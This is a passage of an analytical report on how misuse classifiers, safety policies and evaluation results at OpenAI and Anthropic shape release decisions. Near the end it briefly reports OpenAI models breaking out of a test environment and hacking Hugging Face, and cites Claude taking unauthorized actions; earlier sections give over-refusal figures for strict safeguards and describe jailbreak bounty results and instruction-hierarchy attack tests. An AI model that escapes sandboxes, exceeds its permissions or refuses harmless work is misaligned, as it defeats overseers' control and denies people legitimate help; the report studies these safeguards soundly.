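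### Learning rules from examples, or reading them

An ordinary misuse classifier learns a policy only from labeled examples. People apply the policy to thousands of messages and label each one safe or unsafe, and training adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the labels. This works well as long as the policy stays the same. When the policy changes, some of the labels become wrong, so people have to correct them and retrain the classifier.

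Safety Reasoner receives the policy every time it judges something. OpenAI trained it on labelling tasks and rewarded it for agreeing with human experts, to teach it to apply policies, including ones it had never seen. *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of several such models, gives gpt-oss-safeguard the policy in one message and the conversation to judge in another. The model writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict.

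OpenAI suggests that a forum for video game players could use gpt-oss-safeguard to find posts about cheating. Suppose that the forum has this policy:

> Flag posts that explain how to cheat. Cheating means running outside software that alters the game.

A player writes, "Jump twice in the corner behind the windmill and you'll fall through the wall and skip level two." The trick needs no outside software, so the post is allowed. The forum's owner then rewrites the second sentence:

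> Cheating means running outside software that alters the game, or using a bug to skip part of it.

The same post now breaks the policy, and the new wording applies from the next message the model reads. A trained classifier would have learned from examples that labeled posts about bugs as acceptable, and somebody would have to find and relabel all of those examples.

The edit may also catch posts the owner wasn't thinking about. Another player writes, "I fell through the wall behind the windmill and missed level two, please fix this." That is a bug report, but readers could also use it to find the hole. The owner can find such cases by running the new wording on old posts before using it on live ones.

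### Accuracy and cost

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the models on three sets of messages. For the first, OpenAI gave each model several of its own policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model classified the message correctly under every policy. The other two columns give F1 scores, which combine the share of bad messages a model catches with the share of its flagged messages that are actually bad.

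| Model | Right under every policy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat, a public set (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the extra training | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

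The test is strict, so a model can score 52.2% and still be right on most individual policies. If each message came with five policies, and mistakes under one were independent of mistakes under another, a model that was right 88% of the time on each policy would score about 53%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown.

Safety Reasoner leads GPT-5 Thinking by nine points on OpenAI's own policies but by almost nothing on ToxicChat. One would expect this, because OpenAI trained the model to agree with its own experts. All six models in the table work by reasoning, so the results don't show how they compare with an ordinary classifier. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that training one may be worth the extra work for complex risks.

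Reading a policy every time is also slow and expensive. *LPG* (2026) found that similar models were more than ten times slower when they wrote out their reasoning. To reduce this work, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content worth checking. In some cases Safety Reasoner runs alongside the product, so users don't have to wait and the system can still step in if it finds something unsafe.

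Even so, safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total compute in some launches, according to OpenAI, which doesn't name the launches or give a typical share. A safety team with this kind of tool can therefore need a lot of computing power from the rest of the company.

### Strict at launch, looser later

OpenAI said in 2025 that when it releases a new model, it often starts with stricter policies and devotes a lot of computing power to Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns what the real risks are. By then it was using the tool to block unsafe pictures and videos as its image generator and Sora 2 produced them, and to review conversations about biology and self-harm. OpenAI has since closed the Sora app, but the approach is still in use.

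OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards for a model released in September. A fast classifier flags conversations about dangerous areas of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. In those conversations, "a specially trained safety reasoner similar to gpt-oss-safeguard" assigns the answer to a category in a list of threats, and blocks it if the category is too dangerous. In OpenAI's tests, this reasoner performed about as well as GPT-5.5, a much more general model.

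Only part of this system is easy to edit. A new rule has no effect on conversations that the fast classifier doesn't pass on. OpenAI also uses classifiers that detect patterns inside the main model while it writes, and it has to train and tune those separately for every model. Trained parts like these can still delay a release, as Anthropic's misuse classifiers have.

OpenAI's strict start affects its users. When it launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it warned that some users might find the new cyber classifiers annoying until it had tuned them, according to TechWyse's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5 With Expanded Agentic Capabilities*. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it also said it expected Astra to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused,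 up from 66.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed only 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%, so it refused them nearly five times as often. Some of that strictness comes from the model's training, so OpenAI couldn't remove all of it by rewriting a policy.

None of these accounts includes a dated example of a rule that OpenAI later loosened, along with the evidence that persuaded it. However, OpenAI has published results for looser treatment of particular users. It offered GPT-5.5 at several levels of access, and the most permissive required stronger identity checks. In tests that requested a working demonstration of a software flaw, Astra completed 2.4% of requests under its normal safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for organisations that defend computer systems. This kind of relaxation depends on evidence about the user, which OpenAI can collect beforehand,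 whereas relaxing a rule for everyone requires evidence about the risk, which takes much longer to collect.

### Influence after the launch meeting

An editable policy gives its authors direct influence over a product, whereas OpenAI's Model Behavior team could only give advice in April 2025. If a policy team decides that answers about a certain toxin are too detailed, it can change a sentence in the policy and the product will behave differently, perhaps the same day. The change doesn't require anyone to postpone anything, so the head of product may have no reason to object or even notice.

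A classifier's connection to the product matters more for its makers' influence than the technique does. Anyone could also have edited the prompts behind OpenAI's EmoClassifiers in an afternoon, but their makers didn't gain this influence because ChatGPT didn't act on the results.

Rules that are easy to edit also make it harder to argue for a delay. In the hypothetical launch described earlier, the safety lead wanted three more weeks because the classifier blocked too many harmless questions and an outside tester had got past it. With a tool like Safety Reasoner, the head of product can reasonably reply that the company should launch on the 14th under strict rules and loosen them when the data comes in.

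That reply deals with the harmless questions, because the company can decide whether annoying students for a few weeks is acceptable. It does much less about the tester. Someone who gets past a classifier by disguising a request has usually exploited a weakness in how the model reads messages, and stricter policy wording won't fix that. Editing the policy in the second week also can't take back instructions that someone obtained in the first. A safety lead with an adjustable tool should therefore expect to lose arguments about excessive blocking, and would do better to ask for more time only when attacks work.

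OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release while it strengthened and tested its protections, so it hasn't treated adjustable safeguards as a full substitute for waiting.

Starting strict is useful because anyone who wants looser rules has to argue for them, but the evidence that arrives after launch mostly favours loosening. Suppose a strict biology rule blocks 10,000 answers in its first month, and reviewers find that 190 of a sample of 200 were harmless. The product team can then point to about 9,500 harmless answers that were blocked, and many of the customers affected will have complained. The other 500 or so might include one that would have done great harm, but nobody will see that harm because the rule prevented it. A safety team that agrees to launch strict and relax later should decide before launch what evidence would justify relaxing the rules, much as Google's developers agree to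 an error budget before any requests fail.

### Who may edit the text

At least two groups at OpenAI write rules. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Model Policy Manager* places the Model Policy team in Safety Systems and lists "rapid policy taxonomy iteration" as part of its work, meaning frequent revision of the categories that models use to judge content. The Astra monitor blocks answers according to such categories, so this team probably has considerable direct control over it. If the team still belongs to Safety Systems, it has been under Mia Glaese since the merger with research.

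A separate product policy group works closer to launch. OpenAI advertised for a cyber specialist in that group to work with product, engineering, safety and legal staff on enforcement guidance and launch decisions.

The head of that group did not have final say over the rules it wrote. Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would get an "adult mode" for erotic content. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president of product policy, told colleagues she opposed it. OpenAI fired her early in 2026, citing an allegation that she had discriminated against a male employee. She calls the allegation "absolutely false", and OpenAI says her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised, according to Futurism's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

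OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the reversal to objections from staff, investors and advisors. Beiermeister's objection may have contributed, but people with other kinds of power over the company had also objected before the decision. The chief executive and the press notice a change this large but not small changes of wording, so the people who make those small changes probably have more freedom.

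OpenAI's formal approval of a launch may not cover those small changes. OpenAI's leaders approved Astra's safeguards as they stood in September, and it is much less clear who has to agree when somebody rewrites a category in November. A company could adapt Thurgood's sample policy, which freezes all changes to a service except urgent fixes, so that policy staff could tighten a rule at once but would need a second signature from outside the product group to loosen one.

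### Rules supplied by the product

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard lets whoever runs the model choose the rules it applies. *OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025) reports that businesses that wanted their own rules used to have to train their own classifiers. Now a shop or a forum can change its rules by editing a document. It no longer needs a safety team to build a classifier, but it still needs someone who can write a good policy.

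OpenAI found that even experienced teams struggle to write these policies. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), it published ready-made policies on six subjects, including graphic violence, dangerous challenges and romantic roleplay. It urged developers to adapt them and noted that they don't include everything in its internal policies. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which advised on the texts, said they helped set a "safety floor". But developers can delete any part of the policies, so they set a minimum only for those who choose to keep them.

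A small company with no policy specialist will probably still copy most of the default text it is given, so OpenAI's view of what is suitable for a sixteen-year-old could spread to products that it has never examined. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell whom Nolan quotes, warned that if the whole industry adopted OpenAI's standards it would risk "institutionalizing one particular perspective on safety". There is some sign of variety, since the organisation everyone.ai, which also advised on the teen policies, has written its own policy on chatbots that encourage young people to rely on them too much.

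The same design could shift control within an AI company. A central safety team might run the model while each product group supplies its own policy. The team would then maintain the tool but no longer determine its classifications, so product groups would depend on the team for software and hardly at all for its judgement.

A company could instead divide the text between the safety team and the product group. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to put instructions in the system message ahead of those in the developer message, so the safety team could write compulsory rules in the first and leave the second to the product group. It is uncertain how well this would hold. OpenAI's published tests cover attempts by users to get around higher-ranking instructions, and both models did worse than the originals on several of them. In one test, a user tried to make the model output a forbidden phrase,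 and the smaller model resisted 51% of the time, down from 64% before the extra training. These tests used the models as chatbots, which isn't their intended use, and a product group is unlikely to attack its own company's classifier. It also wouldn't need to, because OpenAI lets developers decide whether their product acts on the classifier's verdicts.

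## Anthropic's misuse classifiers: a tool whose readiness decides the release date

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses trained classifiers to stop people getting help with weapons. OpenAI can reword a policy in an afternoon, but to change the rules a classifier has learned from examples, engineers have to retrain it and test it against attackers again. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because these classifiers weren't good enough. By then, Anthropic had been working for well over a year to make them cheap enough to use, and had adopted, and later loosened, a policy that tied releases to safeguards.

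### How the classifiers work

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get past this training. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a second defence, in which separate models check users' requests and Claude's answers.

To build its classifiers, the company's Safeguards Research Team begins with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what Claude may and may not help with. Recipes for mustard are allowed, but recipes for mustard gas are not. Claude then writes many sample questions and answers, both permitted and forbidden. The team varies them by translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It trains the classifiers on these examples, along with harmless questions from a contractor so that the classifiers don't flag too many legitimate requests. When a new danger appears,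 the team can change the constitution and have Claude write new examples instead of relabeling thousands of old messages. The team still has to test whether attackers can beat the retrained classifier, which takes much longer.

To test the first prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would make Claude answer all ten forbidden questions in detail. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and needed so much computing power that the company doubted it would be practical.

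The team then built a lighter version. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and increased compute use by 23.7%.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack this version for a week. It held for five days, but by the end four people had obtained answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic pointed out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack, because an automatic grader immediately told people whether an answer was detailed enough and the team made no repairs during the week. That is fair, but a real attacker may also have more than a week.

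### Why the cost matters to product teams

If a classifier adds 23.7% to the computing needed for each answer, the same chips can serve about 19% fewer requests. A product group might accept this for one dangerous model, but it would have a strong incentive to look for a weaker filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) conceded that the extra computing and the refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of the earlier system. The paper is by Anthropic researchers, so this was the company's own view.

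They first replaced the separate checks on requests and answers with a single classifier that reads both together. It was harder to beat but cost half as much again. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, about a third of the size, to screen everything and pass on anything suspicious. Because the small classifier doesn't refuse anything itself, it can afford to be wrong often. It passed on about 10% of traffic, so the cost compared with running the large classifier on everything was

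1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

In the final version, the first screen is a probe, a simple calculation on the signals Claude produces internally while it writes an answer. Claude already produces these signals, so reading them takes almost no extra computation.

| Design | Serious weaknesses found by human attackers | Rate per million attempts | Approximate added computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 24% |
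| One classifier reading both sides | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 36% |
| Small classifier in front of a large one | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 7% |
| Final version, with probes | 1 in 198,000 | 5 | 1% |

The two middle overhead figures are estimates calculated from Cunningham and colleagues' ratios. The percentages depend on which Claude model the classifiers guard, because a classifier of a given size adds proportionally less compute to a bigger model.

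The fall in cost is much better established than the improvement in security. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found about 3.7 weaknesses on average, but would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Expert attackers working outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third design, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that nobody had found one for the final version.

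The final version also refused fewer harmless requests: 0.05% during a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. For a product with ten million requests a day, that would cut unnecessary refusals from about 38,000 to 5,000 a day.

In Emerson's terms, a cheaper classifier makes every substitute less attractive. A head of product who objects to a 24% increase in computing costs has a business case, and the chief executive may agree, but an objection to a 1% increase is hard to take seriously. So the lower cost probably strengthened the safety team's position, even though the team reduced it to please the people who depend on the classifiers.

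The lower running cost does not shorten the time needed to build the classifier. Attacks on the final version alone took more than 1,700 hours. Anthropic designed the classifier for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and would have to repeat at least some of the work for a new kind of danger. Once a tool costs almost nothing to run, product and safety staff will mainly argue about whether it is ready.

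### A warning days before Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In mid-February 2025, shortly after the public demonstration, senior members of Anthropic's safety team sent Amodei a message. They were worried that, without the right safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help someone make a biological weapon. The model was due for release within days, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion.

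According to Bloomberg Businessweek, the frontier red team, which tests models for severe dangers, was at a security conference in Santa Cruz. Its members worked from a hotel room with experts from the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and Amodei joined by video. The team offered to work through the night and finish in 72 hours, which would have kept the launch on schedule. Amodei told them, "If you do that, you will not do a good job," and asked them to take longer.

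The tests took almost a week. The team concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the delay "painful", though its exact length is unclear.

Amodei decided to test for longer. The results were reassuring, so he didn't have to decide whether to launch a model that the team considered dangerous. The classifiers didn't determine the outcome either, although a bad result would have raised the question of whether they were ready to protect the model.

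OpenAI also spent about a week testing GPT-4o in 2024, but its leaders had fixed the launch date and the testers had to work around it. At Anthropic, the testers offered to fit their work to the launch date, and the chief executive, Amodei, refused. A safety team can therefore have direct access to the chief executive and still feel responsible for meeting the launch date. This account comes mainly from Amodei and flatters him, so the staff might remember the pressure differently. But he had little reason to invent his own safety staff's wish to rush.

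### What the Responsible Scaling Policy required

Anthropic had prepared for this kind of warning with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ranks models by how dangerous they are, roughly as American laboratories rank the germs they handle. A model at AI Safety Level 2, or ASL-2, might explain how to make a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than someone could find with a search engine. A model at ASL-3 could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon.

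Once a model reached ASL-3, Anthropic had to protect it better against theft and misuse. Until those protections were ready, it had to weaken the model, block some of its answers or keep it from the public. In practice, this rule made the classifier team's work a condition of release. The policy didn't require Constitutional Classifiers by name, but by February 2025 Anthropic was already hoping that they would let it release models above the weapons threshold, and it had no other defence against jailbreaks with comparable test results.

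Under the policy in force in 2025, staff wrote reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided together whether the safeguards were sufficient. The Responsible Scaling Officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. Before going ahead, the two had to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission. Neither Kaplan nor the chief executive worked for the head of product, but both had a large stake in the company's success.

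Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It hadn't established that the model was above the threshold, but said it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models, so it applied the protections as a precaution. They included classifiers that checked conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in real time. Anthropic had been strengthening its safeguards in anticipation, and nothing it published suggests that the launch had to wait for them. The policy may have sped up work on the classifiers without ever giving the people building them an occasion to ask for a delay.

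Anthropic loosened the policy nine months later. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on every leading developer, so a company that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. According to Semafor, a board member wrote that the new approach allowed more flexible responses than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

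The revised policy still provides for delay, but only while Anthropic has a lead over its competitors and lacks a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The old commitment was the kind of promise from leaders that Baker, Gibbons and Murphy describe, and Anthropic's leaders openly changed their minds about it. Any safety staff who had relied on the old rule to delay a release now had to rely more on persuasion.

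### Fable 5 waits for its safeguards

Anthropic did hold back a powerful model two months after loosening the policy. In April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a group of organisations that defend computer systems or supply critical software. The model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a Mythos model needed 31 minutes to write a working attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. Anthropic said at the time that wider access would depend on building strong enough safeguards.

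On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. It said that it had improved the safeguards and that they were "now robust enough for a general release". Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails in place".

Product managers rarely explain a launch date by the state of a safety tool. The explanation was also good publicity, because customers and governments were nervous about the model and wanted to hear that the company had waited for a reason. Anthropic might have had other reasons for starting with a small group, such as a shortage of chips. But it had said in April that a wider release depended on the safeguards, before anyone knew when they would be ready, which makes the explanation more believable than one offered only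 afterwards.

The team also made the classifiers' mistakes less annoying. When one of them flags a request to Fable 5, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told about the switch (The Hacker News, 2026). Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to AiNews. That is far more than the 0.05% of harmless requests that the earlier weapons classifiers refused, although the two numbers measure different things. Fable 5's classifiers cover computer security, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities, and Anthropic set them strictly on purpose.

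Switching models lowers the standard a classifier has to meet on harmless requests before launch. A student whose biology question goes to Opus 4.8 still gets an answer, so the product group has less to complain about and the safety team can launch with a cruder classifier. Like OpenAI's strict starting rules, switching doesn't stop attackers the classifier misses. If a classifier still delays a launch, it is probably because too many attacks get through.

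### Four delays in one essay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed principles for a federal AI law and listed steps Anthropic had already taken towards them. Four of these steps slow something down, but only one has a stated connection to the misuse classifiers.

| What Anthropic delayed | Stated reason | How long |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers below the required standard | Until the classifiers improve |
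| Full internal use of a frontier model | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | No period given |
| Pre-training of the next generation of models | Better protection against theft, and better alignment | From November to January at least |
| Use of a new frontier model for research on improving later models | More time to study the new model first | 14 days after training, as an experiment |

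News reports tended to merge the release pause with the six-week training delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treated them as one, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) presented the training delay as a delayed release. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) correctly described it as a delay to training, and *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) also kept the release pause separate.

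Anthropic put off pre-training a new model until January. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a model, so that model didn't exist yet. The release pause applied to models that already existed, and Amodei gave no date for ending it.

Johnson quotes him as writing that Anthropic had paused general release, "pushing back some model launches", until it could improve the misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". He gave this as an example of a costly delay the company had already accepted.

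The restriction on internal use relied on safety tools other than misuse classifiers, which check what customers ask for. One was monitoring, which tracks what a model does when employees give it access to the company's systems. Because the restricted model's users were colleagues, the people responsible for monitoring may have had to defend the limits to researchers who wanted to use it.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic planned to use some of the time to build highly restricted computing clusters and replace software from outside suppliers, according to a TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Smaller-scale research was continuing, and Amodei expected it to recover part of the lost time. The delay is separate from a temporary pause in some training and cybersecurity tests that Anthropic had disclosed on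 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) links that pause to specific incidents. OpenAI's pause over GPT-6 Astra similarly followed an alarming result.

### Who decided that the classifiers weren't ready

The release pause is strong evidence that a safety tool can delay a launch. Anthropic already had the classifiers that protected Fable 5, so it presumably could have put them on the next model and launched on time, just as OpenAI's fallback plan was meant to keep GPT-4o on schedule. But Anthropic decided that the weaker classifiers weren't good enough.

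Anthropic also reassigned staff. According to Nolan, it had already transferred dozens of technical staff from model development to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. In the hypothetical launch at the start, lending the safety team ten engineers was a way to keep the release date. Anthropic both delayed its launches and moved staff, although it hasn't said how many of them are working on classifiers.

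Amodei wrote "we" throughout his account of the pause, just as OpenAI did when it explained the sycophantic update. Several facts are not public:

- who found that the classifiers fell short, and who proposed the pause;
- whether the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or anyone on the product side had to agree, and whether anyone objected;
- what the standard is, how far below it the classifiers were, and which kinds of misuse they missed;
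- which models Anthropic held back, and for how long.

The most natural explanation is that the classifier team tested its tool against a more capable model and reported that too much got through, and that leadership accepted the report. This would be real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, since Amodei could hardly measure a classifier's weaknesses himself. He insisted on longer tests in February 2025, so he would plausibly accept such a report.

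But executives could equally have set the standard. The classifiers might have performed as well as they did in June, or better, and still have failed because Amodei or Kaplan decided that a more capable model needed more protection. In that case, the safety team would have measured the classifiers' performance, and the executives would have set the threshold that delayed the release. People who can set a standard can usually lower it too, so the team's influence would depend on how long the executives stayed cautious.

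Anthropic may also have had less flattering reasons for the delays. It had sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, while more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters. Just before that, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic wasn't a safe AI lab. Amodei was also asking Congress to restrain the whole industry, and he could make that request more credibly if his own company was already holding back. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Many things affect a share price on any one day, but investors evidently didn't regard the delays as a disaster.

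These motives explain the announcement better than they explain the pause. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently" paused general release, so the company was losing sales before it could gain any publicity. The training delay fits the political explanation better than the pause does, because it didn't reduce immediate sales and he presented it as a demonstration of the company's principles.

The delay still put Anthropic at a considerable competitive disadvantage. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had also independently estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that pace continues, the classifier team will have roughly half as long to prepare for each step in ability. It may have to ask for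 delays more often, even if its own work is improving.

No public account so far describes Anthropic's safety staff winning a delay that Amodei opposed. In February 2025, he wanted more time than they had asked for, and in November 2026 he announced the pause himself. The classifier team may well have power in Emerson's sense, since people at Anthropic seem to take its reports seriously, but that power has not been visibly tested.

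### Critics of the delays

Critics of the essay focused mostly on the training delay and the 14-day wait. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction and supported several of its proposals. But the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group where Lifland works, used its model to estimate that a six-week delay to pre-training, with other research continuing, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate.

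The 14-day wait did better in the model, which predicted that if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest model and found that the 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They explained that researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the same group's modelling, so they don't confirm each other. Lifland also stressed how uncertain the numbers were.

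Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared Anthropic's offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was more measured about the company's record, writing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't.

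Lifland also disagreed with Amodei about what should trigger a delay. Amodei favours blocking the training or release of models that become more capable without matching improvements in safety. According to Johnson, Amodei likes this approach because it gives companies a reason to build better safeguards. The release pause gives Anthropic the same incentive, because it can resume launches as soon as the classifiers improve. The AI Futures Project would prefer to limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research, regardless of how good their safeguards are.

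Amodei's version gives safety teams more influence, because everyone in the company wants the teams' tools to succeed, but it also puts more pressure on the teams to declare those tools ready. A limit on computing wouldn't depend on anybody's judgement of a classifier. Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is this immature, so he would rather have a government make them, despite the problems that would bring, than trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

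The classifier team's leverage is also limited to one kind of danger. Lifland and the other critics mainly fear what happens when a company uses its best models to build better ones, which it can do without releasing them. An unfinished misuse classifier can delay a model's public release for months while the company's researchers go on using the model.

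## GPT-6 Astra: an evaluation result that slowed training and release

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 suggested that the model might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. In response, OpenAI stopped some of its staff's work on the model and delayed parts of its release. It also expanded a monitoring service whose alerts can halt a training run. OpenAI still released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the finding, so it is debatable how much the result slowed the company down.

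### What the Preparedness Framework required

The rule behind the slowdown comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy OpenAI first published in December 2023. In a May 2026 document about new laws in California and the European Union, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so the 2025 version applied to Astra.

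The framework covers only severe harm, meaning events that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| General meaning | The model makes an existing danger significantly worse | The model creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent |
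| In cybersecurity | It can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and using flaws that matter in practice | It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
| Before release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | The same |
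| During development | Security controls, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Safeguards whatever the release plans, and a halt to development until OpenAI has specified what would be good enough |

A High rating gives safety staff grounds to delay a release, and a Critical rating gives them grounds to delay research. But the 2025 document includes examples of safeguards only for High models. OpenAI had agreed to stop at the Critical threshold without setting conditions for resuming. Under Google's error budgets, a release freeze ends when the service is back within its target, and anyone can check whether it is. At OpenAI, whoever wrote the safeguards standard for Critical models would determine how long the halt lasted.

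OpenAI seems to have known this part was unfinished, since it wrote in 2025 that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

Staff first run automated tests. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or it can ask for slower work, such as testing by human experts. It also considers a separate report on the safeguards before making its recommendation on the release. It is supposed to keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

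The chief executive or a designee makes every final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members and its chair. They can decide without the group, which in the framework's words cannot "filibuster". This removes the kind of power Emerson described, because the group gains nothing by withholding its recommendation. A committee of OpenAI's board can review the leaders' decisions, and the board can reverse them.

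Another clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that loosening its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. A product group could use the clause to argue for looser requirements, and safety staff couldn't answer with a better test because the argument concerns another company's conduct. The conditions are fairly demanding, though, and OpenAI didn't invoke the clause in its August and September posts about Astra. Rivals can also affect decisions less visibly, because the Safety Advisory Group considers other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

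### From the Hugging Face incident to the release

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. Astra was not one of those models. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked the work case by case before letting it resume.

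The later events followed quickly:

- In the first week of August, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".
- On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.
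- On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned run of this kind was still on hold.
- On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large run that it had paused.
- On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity and judged the safeguards sufficient for release.
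- On 3 September, it released Astra.

The finding was based on expert judgement as well as scores. ExploitBench gives a model a known software flaw and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Astra scored 100%, but some of these flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Human experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

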